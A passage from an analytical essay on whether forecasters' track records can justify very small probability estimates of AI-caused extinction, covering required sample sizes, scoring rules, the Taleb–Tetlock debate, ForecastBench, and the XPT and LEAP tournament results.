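With the log score, F gains about $\varepsilon - p$ when nothing happens and loses $\ln(\varepsilon/p)$ when something does. The same steps give an average lead of $\varepsilon^2/4$ and a variance of about $\varepsilon^2/4$, so

$$N \approx \frac{2.71 \times 4}{\varepsilon^2} \approx 108{,}000$$

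With either score, the comparison therefore takes roughly 100,000 questions instead of a hundred million or a trillion. Only about 1,000 of these have true probabilities below 1%, and the rest contribute nothing to the comparison. Someone who could pick out those 1,000 in advance would need no others.

About five of the 1,000 events will happen, whereas G's forecasts imply ten. Because so few of them happen, the normal approximation understates the requirement, which is probably a quarter to a third higher.

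### How many rare events a record contains

One person's record is unlikely to contain even a thousand questions with forecasts below 1%. Mellers and colleagues describe over a million forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, but these concerned only about 500 events, and each event supplies only one outcome no matter how many people forecast it.

Individual forecasters' records are smaller. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) analyses predictions by 44 superforecasters about 123 events, 23 of which happened. Each event attracted 24 forecasts on average, so each person covered about 68 events. The paper also replaced forecasts of 0% and 100% with 0.1% and 99.9% to avoid infinite values. That change would hide any difference between one in a thousand and one in a million.

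Few of these questions were about rare events. Philip Tetlock, Yunzi Lu and Barbara Mellers write in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that the tournament's organisers chose questions to which their experts gave a 10% to 90% chance of a "yes" answer. Forecasters in such tournaments do sometimes give probabilities of 1%, often because a deadline is close and nothing has happened. Those forecasts test whether someone notices that time has almost run out, which is a different skill from judging a remote risk decades ahead.

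### Counting events

A simpler test than comparing scores is to count the questions that pass without an event. If $n$ independent events each have probability $r$, the chance that none happens is $(1-r)^n$. Once this falls below 5%, a run of $n$ questions without an event excludes the rate $r$ at the 95% level.

| Rate | Questions without an event needed to exclude it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
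| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.38% | 787 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

A forecaster's record can reveal some inflated tail risks. Someone who kept giving a 1% chance to one-in-a-million events would look wrong after about 300 of them. But no human forecaster's record could realistically distinguish one in a million from one in ten million.

A record could even separate 0.38% from 3%. Suppose two people forecast the same 157 independent events, and one always says 0.38% and the other 3%. The first expects less than one event and the second expects nearly five. One event or none would exclude 3% at the 95% level, and there is an 88% chance of such a result if the true rate is 0.38%. Three or more events would exclude 0.38%, and two would exclude neither rate.

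It is hard to find 157 questions that are independent of one another and similar enough to AI extinction for the result to matter. A forecaster's record on unlikely election results, for example, would show how well they judge those, but not necessarily how well they judge extinction risk.

Higher estimates of AI risk avoid the problem of sample size. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group of concerned experts gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. Ordinary tournaments contain plenty of forecasts around 20%, and a few dozen questions are enough to identify a forecaster who regularly gives that probability to events that almost never happen. Critics can still say that such a forecaster exaggerates only when the subject is AI, but that objection concerns transfer (whether accuracy carries over to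 a new subject), not sample size.

### Calibration at the extremes

The best-known evidence about small probabilities comes from betting. According to *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026), a study of more than 20,000 horse races found that betting odds overstated low chances of winning and understated high ones. Economists call this the favourite–longshot bias. If people judge extinction in the same way, their small estimates are probably too high.

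But betting odds can reflect preferences as well as beliefs. Some people like a small bet with a huge payout, and will back a longshot at a bad price without having misjudged its chances. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) mentions this and several other explanations, including the way a market works and differences in information. It also finds that calibration on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket depends on the subject, and that pooling subjects can hide large differences. So a market may price unlikely sports results accurately but unlikely political ones inaccurately.

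Combined bets may be a closer comparison, since many arguments for AI extinction need several things to happen together. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) examined parlays on Kalshi, which pay out only if several results all happen. They cost more than the product of the individual prices, and the gap grew with the number of results. Moshrefi attributes the gap to a markup when the market prices the parlay, though we would see the same pattern if people overestimated chains of events. The individual bets were almost perfectly calibrated in the middle of their trading period and much less so near expiry, so a market's calibration can change even when the type of question doesn't.

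Forecasters don't necessarily make the same mistakes about very likely events as about very unlikely ones. *Analysis of 20,000 predictions* (Metaculus, 2016) offers a possible explanation for such a difference among users of the Metaculus forecasting website. The idea is that a seemingly certain event can fail to happen in many ways, some of which forecasters overlook, while an unlikely event can often happen in only one or two ways, which are easier to keep in mind. It's unclear which description fits AI extinction. People who think the risk is high tend to see many routes to disaster, while sceptics see a long list of things that would all have to go wrong.

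Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts of nuclear proliferation and border changes. These forecasts are more relevant than most because they covered fairly rare events over long periods. But the share of cases that changed still ranged from 2% to 23%, so a forecaster could do well on all of them without having to distinguish a 0.4% risk from a 0.04% one.

### Asking people for very small probabilities

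One difficulty is getting people to give a stable number. Morris (2023), writing with the Forecasting Research Institute in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, says that people usually treat a very unlikely event as if it couldn't happen, but tend to give it too much weight when asked to think about it. If so, merely asking about extinction could raise their estimates.

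The wording of a question also affects the answers. When the institute asked members of the public for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey that used odds and gave examples of unlikely events, the median was about 1 in 15 million. In a comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute said that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that it probably mattered less for the XPT's participants, because the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. That's plausible, but the employee was giving an opinion rather than reporting a measurement.

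Ezra Karger of the institute made a similar admission in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, saying that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the XPT's numbers could be too high or too low. This is a reason to distrust the exact value of 0.38%, but not to replace it with a smaller one.

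Morris describes three ways of studying the problem. Researchers can check whether top forecasters contradict themselves when they judge tiny risks. They can ask about simulated worlds in which the right answer is known. They can also ask forecasters to compare a risk with another, such as that of being struck by lightning. Simulated worlds are the most promising for building a record, because researchers can run as many as they like and count the rare events. A forecaster who did well would have shown that they can handle small probabilities, but could still be wrong about AI.

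Narayanan and Kapoor suggest another reason small estimates may be inflated. With the log score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens can never recover, so they think someone with a wide range of estimates will rationally report the higher end. In a footnote, they say more carefully that the best report is the average of the range. If a forecaster thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, the average is about 0.5%, which is half the top of the range and fifty times the bottom. But events that fit this description would happen about 0.5% of the time, so the estimate isn't inflated.

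### Taleb and Tetlock on rare, high-impact events

The essayist and former options trader Nassim Taleb has a more basic objection to forecasting tournaments. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) write about COVID-19, and in particular about quantities like the number of deaths in a pandemic. These are fat-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases account for most of the total, so it takes a very large number of observations to get a reliable average. For one standard example, they say it would take $10^{14}$ observations to match the reliability of an average from 30 observations of a bell-shaped quantity. They estimate that pandemics have a tail so heavy that the theoretical average is infinite.

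They accept that people can forecast whether deaths will exceed some threshold, and that the Brier score suits such yes-or-no questions. But they think the answers are useless for managing risk, because a yes or no leaves out how far above the threshold deaths might go. They call it a "masquerade" to present skill at these questions as skill at assessing extreme risks. They point out that the Netherlands builds its dykes for extreme sea levels, not the average one.

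Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply that superforecasting was never meant to do this. The programme was meant to help intelligence analysts answer questions that would soon be settled, and on more than 400 of them its average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors and the official control group. They compare dismissing this improvement to dismissing a way to improve eyesight by 30% because people still can't see predators miles away.

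They also argue that Taleb can't avoid using probabilities. Someone can always describe how genetically modified crops or a particle collider might cause a catastrophe. Taking some of these stories seriously and ignoring others requires judging how likely they are, even without writing down a number. Better forecasting can make that choice with fewer false alarms. In their rough illustration, a superforecaster who catches half of the real threats raises a false alarm in 16% of the other cases, compared with 31% for an ordinary forecaster who also catches half.

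But they expect the benefits of selecting and training forecasters to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and they concede that nobody has tested whether superforecasters can handle tail risks. They think neither side knows how rare an event has to be before the benefits disappear. The tournament results are therefore hard to cite as direct support for a forecast of 0.38%.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, respond with a formula. Let $X$ be the number of deaths, $P_K$ the probability that it exceeds a threshold $K$, and $G_K$ the expected deaths from cases above the threshold. Then

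$$G_K = K P_K + \int_K^{\infty} P_x\,dx$$

The first term is the probability multiplied by the threshold. The second covers everything beyond the threshold, and with fat tails it can be much larger than the first. Suppose two kinds of disaster each have a 1% chance of killing more than a million people, and their death tolls above that threshold follow Pareto distributions (a standard fat-tailed curve). If the tail exponent is 3, disasters above the threshold kill 1.5 million people on average. If it is 1.13, they kill about 8.7 million. Two forecasters could therefore both be right about the 1% and still expect very different death tolls.

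This argument is strong for wars and pandemics but much weaker for extinction. If $K$ is the whole human population, no death toll can exceed the threshold, so the second term is zero and every extinction forecast refers to the same number of deaths. A small error in the probability still matters a great deal. With eight billion people, a 0.38% risk means about 30 million expected deaths and a 3% risk means 240 million. If extinction doesn't happen, the Brier scores for the two forecasts differ by less than 0.001.

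Tetlock, Lu and Mellers challenged Taleb to be open about the results of his own investment strategies. Taleb and colleagues replied that a single trading record proves nothing, particularly when it can hide tail risks, and that the hedge funds with the best records were the most vulnerable in 2008. A fund can earn steady profits for years by taking on a small chance of ruin. Similarly, a forecaster who treats every rare event as impossible will have an excellent record until one happens.

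*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) also criticises current scoring measures, arguing that they don't penalise forecasters enough for ignoring tail risks. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the measures don't penalise overestimates, and the two criticisms can both be true. Suppose that 100 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening and a forecaster says 0.1% for all of them. There is a 37% chance that none of them happens, and the forecaster then scores better than someone who correctly said 1%. The log score heavily penalises underestimating a rare event that then happens, but many records are too short to include one.

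### Every scored extinction question resolves "no"

A longer record would eventually show who underestimates most kinds of rare event, but not who underestimates extinction, because nobody would be left to score a question that resolved "yes". Every extinction question that anyone scores will therefore resolve "no", however high the risk was.

If 1,000 copies of the world each had a 10% chance of extinction by some date, everyone would die in about 100 of them. In each of the others, survivors who checked the forecasts would find that someone who said 0.1% scored better than someone who said 10%, even though 10% was the correct risk. This is an observation selection effect, because the outcome determines whether anyone is there to observe it.

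The test based on counting events fails for extinction, because people who look back over their history will always find that they survived. Ninety-nine independent questions about coups with no coup rule out a rate of 3%, but ninety-nine years without extinction don't rule out a yearly risk of 3% in the same way. Survival to 2100 would ordinarily count slightly in favour of the lower estimates, though one could argue that even this is too much, for the same reason.

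Tetlock, Lu and Mellers report a similar argument in a footnote, from critics who think nobody can improve forecasts of very rare events. These critics say that it may take centuries to find out who is well calibrated about such events, that even then we will have seen only one run of history, and that nobody will ever know how lucky the world has been to avoid a third world war. People would probably survive many such wars and be able to score the forecasts, so the selection effect is weaker than for extinction, but a bad enough war might also end forecasting tournaments.

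Researchers can avoid the effect by scoring forecasts of rare events that leave plenty of survivors, such as volcanic eruptions, bank failures and coups. A good record on these would be evidence of skill with small probabilities. But these events are quite unlike extinction, so anyone using the record to defend an extinction estimate would have to argue that the skill transfers.

### AI forecasters

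AI systems may soon have the kind of record that humans lack. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. ForecastBench generates some of its questions automatically from data on subjects such as conflicts, the economy and share prices, and takes the rest from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In July 2026 the institute announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which the institute considers the better test of human-like judgment.

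The evidence that forecasting systems match superforecasters is indirect. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it used a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems, and it says this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. When it tested whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, it got a p-value of 0.41. The data therefore can't distinguish the two, which is weaker than showing that they are equal. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

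In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the matter, disputes the claim. It says the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although their method depends on discussion and updating. It also questions whether the AI systems are forecasting or copying market prices. An earlier model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had beaten the market price they were given, after allowing for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

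For small probabilities, the speed at which AI systems can answer questions matters more. Forecasting Research Institute researchers publish a preliminary ranking once at least 225 of a system's data questions have resolved, which usually takes about ten days. At that rate, a system would have 1,000 scored forecasts in about six weeks. If researchers wrote questions about unlikely events, they could run the comparison between F and G on real forecasters.

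ForecastBench can't yet show whether AI systems' small probabilities are reliable. Equal average Brier scores are almost no evidence about the quality of forecasts below 1%, as the calculation for F and G shows. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions resolved so far are mostly automatic ones with the shortest horizons. An AI system that relies on market prices may also copy any bias those prices have near 0% or 100%.

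A thousand automatic questions may also contain much less information than a thousand independent ones. If a stock market crashes, hundreds of unlikely price falls happen together. When every pair of outcomes has a correlation of $\rho$, $n$ questions measure the average rate only as well as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.01, 1,000 questions are worth about 91. Researchers would need to spread their questions over many unrelated subjects and dates. They would also have to decide whether a record still counts after a developer replaces the model behind it.

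These are practical problems, and researchers could probably solve most of them. An AI system could then show that events it gives a 0.4% chance happen about 0.4% of the time, which no human superforecaster has had enough questions to show. But that record would cover share prices, conflicts and other questions with known outcomes, so it would still be doubtful whether the system's calibration carries over to extinction. Its training data may also include published estimates of extinction risk, so if it assigns 0.4% to AI extinction, it may be repeating the superforecasters' number.

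## How forecasters did on AI questions, and whether the accurate ones agree about the risk

The XPT's participants estimated extinction risks and also answered shorter-run questions, enough of which have resolved for the Forecasting Research Institute to check who was accurate. The same people gave both sets of answers within the same few months, so the XPT allows a more direct test than any comparison with elections or nuclear proliferation. It can show whether the more accurate forecasters were more worried about AI or less worried.

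### The tournament and its estimates

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists from universities, research labs and think tanks. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made their forecasts alone, then discussed them online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members of the merged groups debated again and submitted new individual forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process.

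The institute couldn't pay participants for being right about 2100, so it offered bonuses to those who wrote persuasive rationales and also predicted other participants' forecasts accurately. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially moved the other. The format may partly explain this. In the comments under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalls that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten nearly everything, and another wished for calls instead of comment threads. The two sides may therefore have stopped before they had exhausted their arguments.

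The median superforecaster put the risk of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. This gap was larger in percentage points than for any other risk, but it doesn't stand out as a ratio. The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', and for extinction through nuclear war, the domain experts' median of 0.55% was about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons. So part of the disagreement about AI looks like a general disagreement about how easily humanity could die out, which more knowledge of AI wouldn't settle.

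Individual estimates also varied widely around the medians. *Variation in the extinction risk predictions* converts 163 participants' estimates for AI into annual rates, leaving out answers of exactly zero. Converted back to the full period to 2100, the lowest 5% of these estimates were below about one in a million. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, over 100,000 times as high.

The two groups differed in more than expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters). Experts willing to spend four months debating extinction risks may well be more worried than colleagues who never signed up, so the 3% figure may not represent the views of AI experts in general.

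### Accuracy on the first 38 questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, released in September 2025, scored forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known outcomes by mid-2025. Those questions covered AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

The results on AI attracted the most attention. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a summary of the study, gives the average probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome on four measures of progress. MATH consists of contest problems, MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long passages. The fourth measure was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which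 AI systems achieved in July 2025.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Even a good forecaster has to spread probability over many possible benchmark scores, so comparing the groups is more informative than judging the absolute percentages. The experts gave each actual outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But the rapid improvement of large language models probably drove all four, and if they amount to a single question, the ratio is only about 3 to 1. Even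 that is decent evidence that the experts had a better idea of how fast AI was improving.

The superforecasters had some warning that they might underestimate AI progress. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had commissioned forecasts of MATH, MMLU and two other benchmarks, and he checked the first year's results in mid-2022, about when the XPT was running. The true scores lay far out in the upper tail of the forecasters' distributions. Steinhardt writes in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that he and the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress. He then checked the second year's forecasts, including some from the XPT. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises his results as showing that the machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year, while the superforecasters still underestimated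 progress.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Some of their lead on AI may therefore come from specialists' general optimism about their own technology rather than from special insight into language models.

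Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute's explanation is that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or slow-moving quantities that kept moving as before. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggests that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend rule.

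This result weakens the case for citing the participants' judgment on harder questions. Their best defense is that simple rules are no use for estimating extinction risk, since a no-change rule would put the risk at zero every year until extinction happened.

### Whether the accurate participants were more worried

The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared the groups' median risk estimates. It also calculated the correlation between accuracy and participants' estimates of each of several long-run risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant, which suggests that skill at forecasting did not lead participants towards one view of AI risk.

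A rough calculation shows how much a null result like this can rule out. With 169 people, a correlation near zero has a 95% margin of error of about 0.15 in either direction. Scores on 38 questions also contain a lot of luck, which weakens any relationship between the scores and something else:

$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{skill}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting skill. If it is 0.3, a measured correlation of 0.15 corresponds to a correlation of 0.27 with skill itself. Suppose also that participants' log-odds for AI extinction have a standard deviation of 3, which is plausible given how widely they disagreed. Someone one standard deviation more skilful than average would then typically give odds about 2.2 times higher or lower. The study could easily have missed a relationship that weak, but it would probably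 have detected a much stronger one. For one standard deviation of skill to change the odds eightfold, roughly the gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts, the correlation with skill would have to be about 0.7.

That margin of error accounts for chance in who took part but not in which questions resolved. Everyone forecast the same few years, so if language models had stalled in 2023, people who expected slow progress would have ranked higher, and the correlations might be quite different.

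Combining questions on different subjects could also hide a relationship between accuracy and estimates of extinction risk. Forecasters who doubt that dramatic things happen will score well on questions about nuclear and biological attacks that didn't happen and badly on questions about AI, while those who expect upheaval will do the reverse. If the doubters also give lower estimates of extinction risk, accuracy could go with lower estimates on the first set of questions and higher estimates on the second, and the two correlations could cancel out. A correlation for the AI questions alone would avoid this, but it would rest on a handful of outcomes that mostly moved together.

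The participants also differed little in skill, since nearly all were proven forecasters or specialists, and this makes the effect of skill hard to detect. Adding the less accurate public would widen the range but wouldn't help, because the public's answers depend so heavily on the wording of the question. Inaccurate people would look more worried than superforecasters if the institute asked for percentages, and far less worried if it asked for odds.

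So the XPT doesn't show that either camp had the better forecasters. Skill may still matter, but the test was too weak to detect a moderate effect. It also measured what people believed in 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, and many of them have probably changed their minds since.

Outside the XPT, some of the best-known forecasters give higher estimates of AI catastrophe or extinction than the average superforecaster, according to a comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The commenter names Samotsvety, the Metaculus website and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, all of whom Scott Alexander singled out when he wrote up his 2023 forecasting contest. The commenter admits that the sample is tiny and that they may have noticed these examples because they agree with them. These examples are enough to refute the idea that accurate forecasters all think the risk is negligible, but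 not to show which way most of them lean.

### Worried forecasters and the year 2025

A larger group of worried forecasters has since made predictions about AI. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, the website AI Digest invited its readers to forecast the coming year, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. About three-quarters of the participants had some professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

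Their median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly good, and their forecasts about the wider world were worse.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
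| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median participant gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity and 65% for models' ability to act autonomously, but only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Many participants had doubted that models would give meaningful help to people without expert training. A worried group underestimated the danger on a question more relevant to catastrophe than a mathematics score.

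Participants could add a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of these ranges contained it, which looks like good calibration, but only 58% did on revenue. Each figure describes more than a hundred people forecasting the same outcome, so an unexpected jump in revenue would make most of them wrong together, and seven outcomes are too few to establish anyone's calibration.

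These forecasters can't fairly be ranked above the superforecasters of 2022, because they looked one year ahead instead of about three, and many of them answered after OpenAI had announced o3, which raised the best known score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 25%. Epoch AI compared those who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later, but did not compare people by how worried they were. The group that expected them later did slightly better on the benchmarks, averaging 0.059 against −0.014, where individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. That difference is well within chance (p = 0.39).

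That comparison shows that a benchmark record may imply little about larger questions. Two people can expect the same benchmark scores and disagree by decades about when machines will match humans, because one thinks the benchmarks measure what matters and the other doesn't. Epoch gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued for much longer timelines. If good benchmark forecasts don't show whose timelines are right, they will show even less about whether the resulting machines would kill everyone.

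### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey that asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. It should eventually provide a long record on AI questions from people who have also estimated the risk, which the XPT did not.

The experts on this panel have underestimated AI too. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader points out in a comment beneath it that the set contained only 15 problems. The four leading models had previously solved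 one each, and three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2's five were a smaller advance than they seemed. That is a fair point about AI progress, but the experts' forecast for 2026 was still too low, because the final figure can't fall below 33% under the question's rules.

Superforecasters may no longer expect slower progress than experts do. In the XPT, they gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, while domain experts gave 9%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AGI by 2047 and the median expert by 2050, assuming that it arrives before 2100. The two surveys used different definitions and participants. But if superforecasters gave extinction only a 0.38% chance in 2022 because they thought AI would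 advance slowly, superforecasters today might give a different estimate.

The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, asked about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines this as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Panellists gave separate answers for a world in which AI progresses slowly up to 2030, so that it remains a capable assistant, and one in which it progresses rapidly and can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. These were the median expert's probabilities that AI would directly cause such a catastrophe:

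| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Most catastrophes of this kind would leave billions of survivors, so these numbers can't replace the XPT's extinction estimates, but they do show that the typical expert on the panel takes the danger seriously. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of global catastrophe this century to AI.

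Superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts about smaller disasters. Their median chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. So superforecasters don't seem to dismiss AI risk in general. Their disagreement with the experts about extinction must lie mainly in how likely they think a serious accident is to lead to everyone's death.

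The two groups gave such similar answers that this question won't help decide between them. If the event happens, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.13 (0.70/0.62). The XPT had the same problem. A comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quotes the finding that the participants most and least concerned about AI agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-run indicators. The Bostrom question is more useful only if it resolves "yes" by 2030, which would favour the experts by nine to one. A "no" would favour the superforecasters by a factor of just 1.09 (0.99/0.91).

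### What the AI record does to the two estimates

Some people who work on AI risk conclude that the superforecasters' opinion should count for almost nothing. People usually defer to someone because that person has a good record on the subject, or works in a field like mathematics, where others can check the work and mistakes don't last. They may also defer to someone who keeps producing arguments that hold up, or who is honest and much cleverer than they are. According to this view, superforecasters meet none of these conditions on AI. They have a poor record on benchmarks, tournaments select people far less strictly than mathematics does, and their case against extinction tends to rest on the fact that past technologies haven't caused it.

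The part about benchmarks is the strongest, because the XPT's AI questions could reveal a transfer error that a record on geopolitical questions can't. The superforecasters erred in the same direction on all four measures of AI progress. Anyone who assumed their transfer error on AI would be small now has reason to assume a larger one, at least for questions about how fast AI improves.

The part about arguments is weaker. Someone will find the safety record of past technologies important if they think of AI as another technology, but irrelevant if they think of superintelligent AI as a new species. A critic who rejects the superforecasters' estimate for this reason may be right, but is relying on their own view of AI and not on anyone's forecasting record.

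The superforecasters did badly on benchmarks, but a defender could still question how much that should count against their extinction estimates. Estimating the risk from AI also involves judging how governments will regulate it and how quickly companies will adopt it, and no one has a proven record on all of these. Other forecasters did better on particular AI questions, and how much that matters depends on whether those questions bear on extinction.

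The LEAP estimates allow a rough test. Suppose that progress must be either slow or rapid, and that the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is 2% in the first case and 10% in the second. If $r$ is the chance of rapid progress, the overall risk is

$$(1-r)\times 2\% + r\times 10\%$$

Someone who puts $r$ at 10% gets an overall risk of 2.8%. If the benchmark results persuade them that they badly underestimated AI, and they raise $r$ to 50%, their estimate rises to 6%. This very large change of mind about the pace of progress only roughly doubles their estimate. Even going from certainty of slow progress to certainty of rapid progress would multiply it only by five, which is less than the factor of eight between the estimates of the XPT's superforecasters and AI experts.

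The answer changes if rapid progress is much more dangerous than the median expert thinks. If the risk is 0.1% in the slow case and 30% in the rapid one, the same change in $r$ raises the estimate from 3.1% to 15%. Benchmark results then matter a great deal, but only to someone who already accepts the 30% figure, which no benchmark forecast has tested.

Another way to use the AI record is to treat each camp's views as a package, so that being right about benchmarks makes its extinction estimate more credible too. A reader who initially trusts the superforecasters and the AI experts equally would average 0.38% and 3% and get 1.7%. If the benchmark outcomes favour the experts by three to one, the average rises to 2.3%. If they favour them by 65 to one, it rises to just under 3%. It can't exceed 3%, because that was the experts' median. Someone who believes the risk is 20% or more gets no support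 from this calculation unless they can point to a group with that estimate and an even better record.

There is also little reason to accept a group's forecasts as a package. The experts gave similarly higher estimates for nuclear extinction, which had nothing to do with language models. If skill and worry went together, the XPT should have found some correlation between them among individuals, though it might have missed a modest one.

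A good record on AI benchmarks is still somewhat better evidence for a high extinction estimate than a good record on geopolitics is for a low one. An extinction estimate depends partly on how fast AI improves, and the superforecasters' mistakes about that suggest that their 2022 estimate was too low, perhaps by a factor of two or so if the first set of LEAP figures is a fair guide. A good geopolitical record gives no comparable reason to lower an estimate. It is most relevant to how governments would react. In the ninth LEAP wave, panellists disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective measures before one killed a tenth of humanity. That is largely a question about politics, and people who have forecast politics well may have the better answer. But neither superforecasters nor AI experts have much of a record on whether very capable AI systems would escape human control.

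## Ways to test a judgment whose outcome will never be seen

Nobody can build a track record of forecasting whether humanity survives losing control of AI. But engineers, volcanologists and epidemiologists have long had to act on expert judgments that no outcome would confirm in time, and researchers have developed partial substitutes for a track record. An analyst can test experts on similar questions with known answers, pay forecasters to predict one another's forecasts, check whether a person's probabilities are consistent, or split an estimate into steps and score those whose outcomes become known.

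### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke and his colleagues developed the classical model in the 1980s to score and combine expert judgments. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe its use during the long volcanic eruption on the island of Montserrat, and in public health and aviation safety. The procedure is close to a formal version of the argument that a forecaster's record supports trust in their other estimates.

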